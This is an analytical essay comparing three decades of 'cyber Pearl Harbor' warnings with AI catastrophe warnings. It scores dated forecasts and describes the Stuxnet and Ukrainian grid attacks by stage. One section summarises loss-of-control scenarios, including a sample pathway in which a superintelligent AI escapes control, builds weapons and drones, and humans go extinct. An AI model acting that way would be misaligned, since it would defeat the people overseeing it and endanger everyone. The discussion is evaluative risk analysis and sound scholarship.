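# Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and what their record implies for AI catastrophe claims

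## What the two kinds of warning claim

A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is a sudden cyberattack on infrastructure that causes deaths, physical destruction or national paralysis. The name refers to the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 on the American naval base in Hawaii. Officials, security experts and companies, most of them American, have used the phrase or a variant in warnings since 1991. Hackers have since cut off electricity, damaged machinery and erased data on computers around the world, but no cyberattack on record has killed large numbers of people or paralysed a country. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) became prominent in public policy much later. The people who issue them say that criminals or states could use AI to do harm on a vast scale, or that humans could lose control of AI systems. Some name human extinction as the worst outcome.

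### From "electronic" to "cyber" Pearl Harbor

The phrase goes back to Winn Schwartau, a computer security consultant who testified at a U.S. House subcommittee hearing on 27 June 1991 (*Computer security*, 1991). In *Information Warfare*, Schwartau (1994) repeated his testimony that government and commercial computers were so poorly protected that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". In the next sentence, he complained that poor security had all but ended Americans' privacy. He was describing a weakness, and he mentioned no attacker or casualties. Much of the book concerns money and information, such as stolen trade secrets, falsified personal records and attacks on the money supply. Schwartau also wrote that his subject was what an adversary could do, not what one wanted to do, and believers and sceptics have argued over that distinction ever since.

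Others soon took up the phrase. Ronald Gove of the contractor Science Applications International told a 1995 conference that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to a press report in Elon University's collection of predictions. The journalist David Perera searched a news database for early uses and found none before June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" (Perera 2012, *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*). He missed Schwartau's use five years earlier. In July 1996 Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick told a Senate panel that a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor would come "at some point".

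By then the subject had widened from computers to the services that depend on them. *War in Cyberspace* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) reported that the Marsh commission, a federal inquiry that began work in 1996, had to examine threats to eight infrastructures: communications, electricity, transport, oil and gas, banking, emergency services, water and government services. At a U.S. Senate hearing of the same period (*S. Hrg. 105-614*), members of the hacker group L0pht testified that a small, skilled team with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), George Smith, an early sceptic, summed up the standard scenario as nationwide blackouts, a looted treasury, dead telephones and unresponsive emergency services, and pointed out that all of it was still hypothetical.

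The supposed attacker kept changing. In *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal*, Conway (2008) found that the emphasis in American media coverage moved from hostile states to terrorists and back. One of her examples is a story the defence analyst John Arquilla wrote for *Wired* in 1998, partly in jest, about an attack by North Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Libya with help from a Colombian drug cartel. In a 2003 book by the journalist Dan Verton, the attackers are al-Qaida members, Russian hackers and disgruntled employees of an energy company. The damage in these stories is much the same.

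### Panetta's speech of October 2012

Leon Panetta gave the best-known version of the warning on 11 October 2012, when he was defense secretary, in a speech to business executives aboard an aircraft carrier that serves as a museum in New York. *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (Trautman, 2016) quotes him telling senators earlier, at his nomination hearing, that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack".

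Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, began with incidents that had already happened. Attackers had flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, which slowed or interrupted their services. A virus named Shamoon had overwritten the data on more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, which had to replace them. Foreign intruders had gained access to some of the control systems that run American chemical, electricity and water plants and guide transport.

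From there he moved to what might follow. An aggressor nation or an extremist group could

- derail passenger trains, or trains carrying lethal chemicals;
- contaminate the water supply of major cities;
- shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

In the worst case, he said, attackers would do several of these things at once and combine them with a physical assault. The result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which he defined as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralyse the nation.

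Panetta's evidence showed that intruders could get into computer systems, but not that they could use that access to derail a train or poison a reservoir, still less that anyone had decided to try. He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the speech as a forecast with a deadline. He also wanted the speech to persuade Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which was stuck in the Senate, and he called the time a "pre-9/11 moment". That aim does not make the warning false, but it helps explain why he dwelt on the most destructive possibilities.

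### What the comparison with 1941 asserts

Taken literally, the analogy means that an enemy state will attack by surprise and that a single blow will be decisive. The CyberWire's *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) lists much the same assumptions: a prepared adversary and a massive sneak attack with crippling effect.

Even sceptics accept that a cyberattack could come as a surprise. James Lewis, a security analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor for *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012) that he could easily imagine one for which the country was unprepared. He could hardly think of one that would kill many people, whereas the Japanese attack killed 2,402. The warnings are less clear that the attacker would be an enemy state, since Panetta himself allowed that it could be extremists. Perera objected that nobody could say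 who the Japanese were supposed to be. He added that Japan's militarism was no secret in 1941 and its attack had a strategic logic, so a digital equivalent would also have to grow out of a wider conflict in which the attacker expected to gain more than it would lose from American retaliation.

Arquilla, who wrote the *Wired* story, rejected the idea of a single blow. In 1941 much of the Pacific fleet lay in one harbour, whereas cyberspace, he wrote, has no "Battleship Row". He still thought that attacks on civilian networks could cripple armed forces that rely on them. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, defended the analogy in *The Christian Science Monitor*. Like Schwartau, he judged adversaries by capability rather than intent, and he argued that any state with strong cyberespionage could cause something that would feel like Pearl Harbor. His conclusion depends on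 that premise, so someone who thinks that motives and the fear of retaliation matter as much as skill will not accept it.

The 1941 attack itself was less crippling than the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" implies. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) cites the political scientist John Mueller, who called the raid a military inconvenience. Most of the damaged equipment was nearly obsolete or soon repaired, and the attack united the American public behind the war that Japan had hoped to discourage.

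Scholars also disagree about what people mean by the term. Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, who study public argument, traced it from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* and found a largely stable meaning of catastrophic physical effects from attacks on critical infrastructure. They argued in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) that officials' attachment to such scenarios had distracted from threats like Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Straub, a computer scientist, found more variety. Some writers use the phrase for a cyberattack that supports a conventional military strike, and others use it for complacency or for infrastructure that nobody defends until disaster comes. The former White House adviser Richard Clarke has even spoken of "daily digital Pearl Harbors".

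Straub splits the analogy into three tests and rates seven incidents against them. The tests are a goal (the attacker wants to deter or hamper the victim), an event (the attack is unexpected, damaging and possibly technically novel) and an impact (the public becomes aware of the threat and demands action). Russia's invasion of Crimea, with the cyberattacks around it, meets all three. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, meets the first two. The theft of some 22 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management counts as an event, although the intruders only copied data.

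The scheme shows which part of the metaphor a speaker has in mind, but an event can qualify easily. Political usage has been even looser. A Cato Institute commentary from December 2020 records that Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had worked for President Trump, applied the phrase to a theory, rejected as false by election security officials, that foreign powers had rigged voting machines. Within days others were using it for SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation that reached government agencies through a supplier's software. Whether a cyber Pearl Harbor has happened depends on the definition, since there have been many embarrassing thefts of data but no cyberattack has caused mass death or paralysed a country.

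### Catastrophe, control systems and accidents

Lewis proposed a stricter test in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 CSIS commentary. To count as a catastrophe, an event must have a "damaging mass effect, including casualties and destruction". The Covid-19 pandemic and California's great wildfires meet this test. A slightly wider definition of cyber catastrophe is a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or deprives a country of essential services for weeks. The second condition covers Panetta's paralysed nation, which Lewis's wording would exclude if there were no casualties or destruction. Both definitions require more than "cyber Pearl Harbor" does, since a single wrecked turbine already counts as physical destruction.

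Most of the feared scenarios involve attacks on industrial control systems, also called operational technology, which are the computers that operate physical equipment. In a water plant, a sensor measures the level of a chemical, and a small computer called a controller compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve. Staff watch the readings on a screen and can step in. Similar systems control circuit breakers in a power grid and turbines in a power station. An intruder in an office network can steal or erase files, but one who can send commands to a controller can move machinery and may be able to falsify what the staff see. Straub describes how Stuxnet did both, altering the commands to centrifuges and reporting normal operation until they broke. Physical safeguards and people who can work the equipment by hand can still prevent a false command from causing a disaster.

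A cyberattack is intentional, unlike an outage caused by error. The immediate effect may be identical, because a mistyped setting, a faulty update and a hostile command can all open the same breaker. But an attacker can choose the worst moment, strike several places at once, hide the cause and return after repairs. Errors do none of this on purpose, but they need no motive, and threats of retaliation can't deter them. Not every deliberate intrusion is an attack. *A Cyber Pearl Harbor?* (Bray 2016), a paper for the US Air War College, adopts a scale by Gary Brown and Owen Tullos that runs from access (getting in and staying in) through disruption (interrupting information or systems without physical damage) to attack, where the foreseeable results include damage, injury or death. The intrusions that Panetta reported were access, the flooding of bank websites was disruption, and the train derailments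 he warned of would be attacks.

Accidents still give some idea of what an attack might do. Lewis used the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as his model for an attack on the grid, and noted that power returned within days. He also wrote that nobody died, which may be wrong because deaths that a power cut causes indirectly are easy to miss. An accidental blackout can show how well a society copes with one failure, but not how it would cope with an enemy who kept causing new ones.

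### What the AI warnings claim

Warnings about AI cover a wider range of outcomes, several of which involve no attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control; and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) instead divides the risks by cause, into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Races and careless organisations mostly make the other dangers more likely, for example when military or commercial competition pushes people to hand decisions to machines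 too early.

Warnings about misuse, which is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, are the AI warnings closest to the older cyber warnings. Someone still has to want the damage, find a target and carry out the plan, but the AI system supplies skill, speed or labour that the person lacked. AI-assisted cyberattacks are one form of misuse, so a hacker who used AI to black out a country for weeks would confirm both a cyber warning and an AI warning.

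Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a definition that policymakers could apply, but found that existing ones differed too much. A search through defence, aviation and nuclear safety did not resolve the problem, so the study turned to two definitions developed through broad consultation, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report. As with "cyber Pearl Harbor", how easily the warning could be confirmed depends heavily on how strictly the term is defined.

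*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden version, in which a single AI agent competently makes and carries out a plan that ends in catastrophe, whether or not it intends that outcome. In the sample pathway, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans, creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humans go extinct. The paper acknowledges that discussion of sudden loss of control has produced few concrete scenarios, because it focuses on preventing such a system or making its goals safe beforehand. Panetta's warning was more specific. An engineer can test whether a hacker could derail a train, whereas the decisive steps in the AI pathway depend on abilities that the scenario assumes from the start.

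Extinction is the most extreme outcome, but a loss of control need not lead to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction separately from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer govern their own future. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning of extinction on 30 May 2023. According to this one-sentence statement, quoted in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta.

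The 2023 statement commits its signatories to very little. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign it as readily as someone who expects extinction. Like Panetta's speech, it calls for action and compares the threat to disasters people already fear. But Panetta was warning of what enemies might do, while several signatories of the statement run companies that build the technology they are warning about.

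Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor have had more than three decades to come true, while warnings of AI catastrophe have had far less time. Both concern unprecedented events, and both come from experts who often have a stake in the response. But a cyber Pearl Harbor requires an enemy who chooses to attack, whereas an AI system could escape control without one. It is therefore an open question whether the record of the cyber warnings is evidence about the AI warnings.

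## Three decades of warnings, scored against what happened

Few of the warnings since 1991 named a date, so events can never prove most of them wrong. Researchers can still examine who issued them, what the speakers meant and what evidence they offered. Lawson and Middleton did this for uses of the Pearl Harbor comparison from 1991 to 2016. They studied how speakers used the comparison to persuade (rhetorical analysis) and sorted statements into categories (content analysis).

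They found that government officials did the most to keep the comparison in use, and that news media repeated officials' claims without questioning them. Academics and people in the security industry objected, but the warnings continued. Officials were often vague about who would attack, and they gave no evidence for many of their claims.

Lawson and Middleton found that "cyber Pearl Harbor" kept a stable meaning, which makes the warnings easier to judge. Speakers mostly used it for catastrophic physical effects, so it is fair to test their warnings against that standard. If they had slowly lowered their claim from wrecked infrastructure to stolen data, a big data theft could count as a success. The lack of evidence is harder to interpret, because officials may have relied on secret intelligence. But the American intelligence agencies, whose analysts see that intelligence, published calmer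 assessments than the speeches. The study also searched for one dramatic phrase, so it found the most alarming statements and missed officials who described the threat in duller terms.

Brito and Watkins (2012), in the Harvard National Security Journal, blamed a wider group for threat inflation, which means stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Besides civilian and military officials, they named members of Congress, defence contractors, journalists, policy experts and academics. Their charge assumes that someone knows the true size of the threat. Forecasts with a deadline offer a partial check, because anyone can compare them with what happened.

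### The expert surveys of 2004 and 2014

In autumn 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, and Elon University asked internet specialists about the coming decade. Pew Research Center (2005) reported 1,286 responses, about half of them from people who had been online before 1993. One statement predicted that, within a decade, the power grid or the country's information networks would suffer a "devastating attack". According to Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the statement and 16% did not respond.

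By autumn 2014 no cyberattack had blacked out a large part of the United States or brought down the internet for long, so the forecast failed on the ordinary meaning of "devastating". But the survey did not define the word, as SC Media's *The terrorists are coming… In ten years!* pointed out at the time, and respondents understood it in incompatible ways. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel counted roughly one devastating attack every six to twelve months and asked whether the survey meant loss of life. Reid Ashe, a media executive, thought viruses and worms had already fulfilled the prediction several times. The writer Fred Hapgood rejected the prediction if it meant a day without internet. Someone who agreed with the statement in 2004 may therefore have expected either a national disaster or another bad computer virus.

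One anonymous respondent came close to predicting what followed. This person wrote that an attack was very likely but would resemble a typical hurricane or earthquake: "troublesome, repairable, but not 'devastating'".

Ten years later, Pew Research Center and Elon University set a clearer threshold in *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014). They asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would "have caused widespread harm to a nation's security" and to its "capacity to defend itself and its people". Widespread harm meant either "significant loss of life" or property losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of 1,642 respondents, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

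The respondents had chosen to take part, and not all were experts. Pew Research Center (2014) invited more than 12,000 people between November 2013 and January 2014, including members of the interested public on its mailing list. About 84% of respondents lived in North America, and a third gave their main area of internet interest as "other". Pew warned that the results describe only the people who answered.

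The forecast failed, though it came fairly close on financial losses. By 2025, no single cyberattack had a known death toll that most people would call significant. The costliest attack, the NotPetya wiper of 2017, caused about $10 billion in losses by the usual estimate, while "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion. Adding up years of stolen trade secrets and ransom payments could produce the higher figure, but the question was about "a major cyber attack". The attack also had to harm a nation's ability to defend itself, which financial losses alone do not show.

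The count of yes votes is less reliable than it looks. Dave Kissoondoyal, a company head who voted yes, wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm by then, only that the risks would exist. Other yes voters argued that major attacks had already happened, citing Stuxnet, although it killed nobody and cost far less than the threshold.

Many of the 39% expected that security would keep improving or that fear of retaliation would deter attackers, and some thought people who profited from fear had exaggerated the danger. Events supported their answer but don't necessarily support their reasons, because the catastrophe may have failed to happen for a reason none of them gave.

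Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, made a milder forecast in the same survey. He expected "damages in the billions" to manufacturers or utilities, building up so slowly that society would accept them as another cost of doing business. He was right about the scale, and NotPetya hit manufacturers, but much of its damage came within days, so he was wrong to expect only a gradual rise. His prediction that companies would have little motivation to defend themselves is too vague to score.

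### Gartner's forecast of deaths

Gartner (2021), an American firm that sells research and advice to companies, made the more concrete prediction that by 2025 attackers "will have weaponized" operational technology "to successfully harm or kill humans". In its July 2021 press release, Gartner cited a shift from attacks that only stop a plant to attacks meant to cause physical harm.

No public record shows that anyone died by Gartner's deadline because an attacker took over industrial equipment. A death caused by a ransomware attack on hospital records would not count, because the forecast concerned equipment. The forecast's other condition, "harm", is much easier to meet. In January 2024 an attack on a heating company left residents of Lviv, Ukraine, without heat in freezing weather, and a lenient judge could accept that as harm. Most readers will remember the prediction of deaths, which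 did not come true, but Gartner could still claim success on the weaker outcome because it joined the two with "or".

The same release contained a second forecast that is less open to argument. It predicted that the cost of attacks "resulting in fatal casualties" "will reach over $50 billion by 2023". The forecast covered attacks on cyber-physical systems, a broader term for computers that act on the physical world. For it to come true, attackers would have had to kill people within about two years, well before the first forecast's 2025 deadline, in attacks costing about five times as much as NotPetya. No fatal attack of this kind is known, so the qualifying cost by the end of 2023 was zero.

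Gartner published these numbers alongside ten recommended security measures, a reference to a report for paying clients and the dates of three security conferences. The measures, such as keeping backups and separating plant networks from office networks, are sensible regardless of the forecast. A commercial motive does not make a forecast wrong, but the release included no calculation that an outsider could use to check the $50 billion figure.

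### How "moderately likely" became "imminent"

*Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (January 2023) reports a survey that the World Economic Forum conducted with the consultancy Accenture. Respondents rated how likely geopolitical instability was to cause a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" within two years. The published results show three answers: "not very likely", "moderately likely" and "very likely". Among cyber leaders, who run their organisations' security, 47% chose "moderately likely" and 46% "very likely", which the report combined into 93%. Among business leaders, the shares were 41% and 45%, combined into 86%.

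The sum combines very different opinions. The survey did not collect probabilities, but suppose, for illustration, that "very likely" meant 80%, "moderately likely" 50% and "not very likely" 10%. The cyber leaders' average would then be about 61%. If the answers meant 60%, 30% and 5%, it would be 42%. Neither average is close to 93%, though even the lower one is high for an event without precedent.

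The wording became stronger as the result spread. The report's summary said that 91% of all respondents believed a catastrophic event was "at least somewhat likely", a phrase that was not among the survey's answers. World Economic Forum (2023) repeated it in an account of the Davos meeting. The press release, World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* (2023), dropped the qualifier and reported that 93% of cybersecurity experts thought such an event "likely", with quotation marks as if the wording came from the survey. Its headline also changed "event" to "cyberattack".

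*Here's how business leaders can prepare for systemic cybersecurity events* (Dal Cin, Doyle and Rohrs, 2023), an article by staff of the Forum and Accenture, uses both versions, with "likely" in the summary and "moderately likely" or "very likely" in the text. In the trade press, iTnews' *A catastrophic global cyber attack could happen in the next two years* reported that the leaders believed a global attack was "imminent". Infosecurity Magazine's *Geopolitical Instability Means a Cyber "Catastrophe" is Imminent* (2023) used the same word in its headline but gave the survey result correctly in the article. This fits Lawson and Middleton's finding that the press repeats such claims uncritically, though some of these journalists also made the claim stronger.

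The sample was also small. The press release cited surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 300 people, but the percentages came from a survey with 117 responses, drawn from Accenture's client contacts and the Forum's own networks. Only 43% of organisational leaders thought a cyberattack was likely to materially affect their own organisation in the same two years. The wording of that question may have differed, but the gap suggests that many respondents expected the catastrophe to affect other organisations rather than their own.

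By January 2025 no cyberattack had caused mass casualties or deprived a country of essential services for weeks, so by that standard the event did not happen. Some respondents may have had a lower threshold in mind, since the survey never defined "catastrophic" and Dal Cin and colleagues wrote of attacks with "sometimes catastrophic economic consequences", giving NotPetya as their example. The two most disruptive incidents of the period still fit the question poorly, because geopolitical instability caused neither. In February 2024 criminals seeking money attacked an American medical payments company, and that July a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The CrowdStrike crash was an accident, so it could count as an "event" but not as a cyberattack.

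A year later, the World Economic Forum again combined different answers into one figure. Its press release *Widening Disparities and Growing Threats Cloud Global Cybersecurity Outlook for 2024* (2024) reported that 81% of respondents felt "more or as exposed" to cybercrime compared with the year before, which includes everyone who thought their exposure had not changed.

### The calmer view of the intelligence agencies

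In March 2013, five months after Panetta's speech, American intelligence agencies said in their yearly threat assessment that there was only a "remote chance" of a major cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure in the next two years, The Christian Science Monitor reported. They were referring to long, widespread disruption, such as a regional power cut. No such attack came, so the forecast was right. It was also easier to get right than the others, because nothing unprecedented happens in most two-year periods.

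In February 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country had to prepare for a "cyber armageddon" but actually faced "a constant and expanding barrage of cyberattacks". Nextgov's *DNI worries about cumulative, not catastrophic, cyber threat* (2015) summed up his concern as death from a thousand cuts. In his written assessment, he called the likelihood of a catastrophic attack "from any particular actor" remote "at this time" (Clapper, 2015). He repeated the judgement to a House committee in September, in *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (Clapper, 2015), and predicted a continuing series of low-to-moderate attacks.

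Clapper still took the danger seriously. According to CBS News' *Russia tops list of nation-state cyber threats against U.S*, the agencies still ranked cyberattacks above terrorism as a threat to national security. But he disagreed with the warners about the form of the harm, expecting spies, thieves and saboteurs to wear down American wealth and security over time.

The words "any particular actor" allow for a higher overall risk of catastrophe than a quick reading suggests. If ten independent groups each had a 2% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 18%. Clapper gave no such figures and did not say how long "at this time" would last, so his judgement cannot be scored. It still described the following decade much more accurately than Panetta's did.

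### The scores

The table lists the forecasts that had a deadline. It includes the milder ones, because listing only failed alarms would make every forecaster look bad.

| Claim | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devastating attack on information networks or the power grid; 66% agreed (Elon University) | Autumn 2014 | None given | Wrong on the ordinary meaning | High: some respondents thought it had already happened |
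| Only a remote chance of a major attack on US infrastructure (The Christian Science Monitor) | March 2015 | Long, widespread disruption | Right | Low, although "remote" is not a number |
| Major attack causes widespread harm to a nation; 61% said yes (Pew Research Center) | 2025 | Significant loss of life, or losses of tens of billions of dollars | Wrong; the largest loss was about $10 billion | Moderate: loss estimates are rough, and "significant" has no number |
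| Billions in damage to manufacturers or utilities (Epstein, in Pew Research Center) | 2025 | Billions of dollars | Right on scale, wrong on gradual build-up | Moderate: unclear whether he meant one attack or many |
| Attacks with deaths cost over $50 billion (Gartner) | 2023 | $50 billion and at least one death | Wrong; no qualifying attack known | Low |
| Attackers harm or kill people through operational technology (Gartner) | 2025 | Any harm to a person | No known deaths; harm is arguable | High: "harm" has no lower limit |
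| Catastrophic event caused by geopolitical instability; 93% of cyber leaders thought it moderately or very likely (World Economic Forum) | January 2025 | None given | No such event | High: "catastrophic" undefined, no probabilities |

The forecasts of disaster did badly, and the two with the clearest thresholds, both in dollars, failed most clearly. These failures are not independent, because the same quiet years count against several forecasts, and people who read the same reports and attend the same conferences can easily share a mistake. The last row is harder to score because the survey did not distinguish respondents who put the chance at 30% from those who put it at 90%. When nothing happens, that is strong evidence against a forecast of 90%, but it does not show that a forecast of 30% was wrong.

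Most other warnings cannot go into such a table because they gave no deadline or said only what could happen. Jamie Gorelick warned of an attack "at some point," which may still come. Panetta told senators what the next Pearl Harbor could be, and a claim that something could happen is not disproved if it never does. C4ISRNET reported that he later renewed the warning, again without a date. In its 2021 release, Gartner also predicted that most chief executives would be personally liable for attacks on physical systems, but gave no deadline for that prediction.

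A forecast can give a number and a date and still be impossible to check. At the launch of the Forum's 2023 report, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, said that cybercrime would be the world's third-largest economy if it were a state, with revenue of $10.5 trillion. Infosecurity Magazine traced the figure to a 2020 report by Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, which had projected what cybercrime would cost its victims in 2025, not what criminals earned in 2023. The projection can't be compared with an actual total because nobody measures the worldwide cost directly. Many victims never report an attack, and there is no agreed way to price lost working time or damage to reputation.

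### The threat that the warnings missed

In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and the emails became public during the presidential campaign. The intruders damaged no infrastructure. They got into some accounts with deceptive emails that tricked people into giving up their passwords. Lawson and Middleton, in C4ISRNET, recalled a 2013 prediction in Investor's Business Daily that the next cyberattack would begin with "You've got mail" rather than "Tora, Tora, Tora", the Japanese signal at Pearl Harbor.

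They blamed the warnings in part for the country's lack of readiness. They argued that people think in metaphors, so officials who imagine cyber conflict as the bombing of a harbour will look for explosions and overlook propaganda. James Lewis similarly argued that by concentrating its resources on infrastructure, the United States had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around", a reference to the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

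The warnings clearly described the wrong kind of attack, but it is much less certain that they caused the lack of readiness. Showing that would require evidence that officials ignored signs of the election operation because they were busy with power grids, or that money for infrastructure would otherwise have gone to protecting campaigns. Clapper's testimony is evidence against this explanation. More than a year before the emails appeared, he told senators, as head of American intelligence, that catastrophe was unlikely and that the Russian cyber threat was "more severe than we had previously assessed". He identified the right country and had a realistic view of the scale, but the United States was still unprepared.

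It is also easy to find a distraction after an attack. Lawson and Valeriano (2020) wrote in *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* that worry about a major hack during the 2020 election had distracted the government from the SolarWinds intrusions. They also cited the columnist Jim Geraghty, who implied that the country had paid too much attention to Russian disinformation after 2016 and too little to the theft of government personnel records in 2015. Critics have thus blamed a focus on infrastructure for missing an election operation and a focus on elections for missing espionage. A government with limited staff will always have been watching something else when an attack succeeds. The distraction argument is a more convincing case against preparing for only one scenario than against preparing for attacks on infrastructure.

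### What the warners got right

The people who warned of catastrophe also predicted that attacks would become more common, come from more groups and reach services people depend on, and these predictions came true. In 2014 Pew listed several developments since its first survey: attacks on Georgian government websites during the 2008 war with Russia, Stuxnet, American charges against five Chinese military officials for hacking, and a breach at JPMorgan Chase that exposed information from 76 million households. A year later Clapper reported that attacks were growing in frequency, scale and severity, and that the range of attackers, methods and victims was widening.

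These trends are hard to measure because companies detect and disclose more intrusions than they used to, so a rising count partly reflects better records. Surveys of how exposed executives feel can't replace a count. The kinds of service affected are firmer evidence, because a closed shop or a dry petrol station is hard to overlook. In 2021 an attack on Kaseya, a little-known supplier of IT services, forced supermarkets in Sweden to close. The same year, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, stopped pumping after criminals got into its computers, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel.

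Later writers also tend to overstate the effects of such attacks. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, which the Ukrainian military used. Dal Cin and colleagues wrote that the attack "accidentally knocked out" wind farms across central Europe. The operators lost their remote connection to thousands of turbines, but the turbines kept producing electricity under automatic control.

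## What attacks on power grids and industrial plants achieved

Unlike the Viasat attackers, who never sent the wind turbines a command, attackers in a small number of other cases reached the equipment itself and stopped or broke it. These cases are the best evidence of what Panetta's scenarios would require, because the attackers began with the kind of access he described.

### The stages between a break-in and physical harm

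Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway studied the first attack on Ukraine's grid for SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training institute, and E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats. The three split such an operation in two. First the intruders get into the control system, which does not yet count as an attack on it. Then they develop a way to affect the equipment, test it and use it. In more detail, the work has five stages:

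- Entry: the intruder gets into a network, often the office network, and finds a route to the control system.
- Learning the process: the intruder works out which device does what, and which command would cause the wanted effect.
- Sending commands: the intruder opens breakers, stops controllers or changes settings.
- Defeating protective equipment: the intruder disables the devices that disconnect a line or shut down a plant when conditions become dangerous.
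- Hindering repair: the intruder erases computers or ruins communication devices so that staff need longer to recover.

An attacker can cause a blackout without interfering with the protective equipment, because opening a breaker is a normal operation. Burning out a transformer or causing an explosion usually requires disabling or bypassing that equipment, which engineers install to prevent such damage.

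### Stuxnet

The American and Israeli program Stuxnet went through nearly all of these stages at the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium, and hid the change with false readings. An early version also interfered with the system that protects the centrifuges from excess pressure. Researchers have traced Stuxnet to 2007 or earlier, and a security company discovered it in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then at the plant.

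Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Two states with very capable intelligence services had spent years targeting a single plant, and the damage was real but temporary.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by hackers. Each customer is an account, so the number of people who lost power was higher.

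The operation had begun around March. The intruders emailed employees Word and Excel files, and a pop-up prompted them to enable macros, small programs inside a document. Doing so installed BlackEnergy 3, which gave the intruders remote access. According to SANS and E-ISAC, the intruders then stole passwords and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required no second proof of identity. They had more than six months to study three different control systems.

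American officials interviewed staff at three Ukrainian power companies for CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a government alert. The officials could not examine the technical evidence themselves, but the accounts agreed. The companies came under attack within 30 minutes of each other. Several intruders locked the operators out of their workstations, then switched off the power by operating the breakers remotely. They did this manually, using software already on the companies' systems rather than malware.

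They also tried to slow the repairs by erasing computers, corrupting the devices that pass commands to substations, and setting backup power supplies to switch off. At least one company's call centre received thousands of fake calls, so customers could not get through. According to SANS and E-ISAC, even an operator who got a workstation back could not use it to reconnect the substations, because the communication devices were ruined.

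Staff switched the equipment back on manually. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. The number of substations affected is less certain. SANS and E-ISAC gave a minimum of 27 and thought the true figure was higher. Lee and Conway later put it above 50 in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*.

SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers. The three companies were affected for much longer and went without automation for almost a year, according to Lee and Conway. The attackers sent commands and hindered repair, but there is no sign that they tried to defeat protective equipment.

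### Two attempts on protective equipment

A year later, on 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation near Kyiv cut off about 200 megawatts of power for an hour, roughly a fifth of the capital's consumption according to OT Security Notes. The attackers were Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. This time they used malware, which researchers named Industroyer or CrashOverride, to send the commands. Lee and Conway estimate that the malware did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015.

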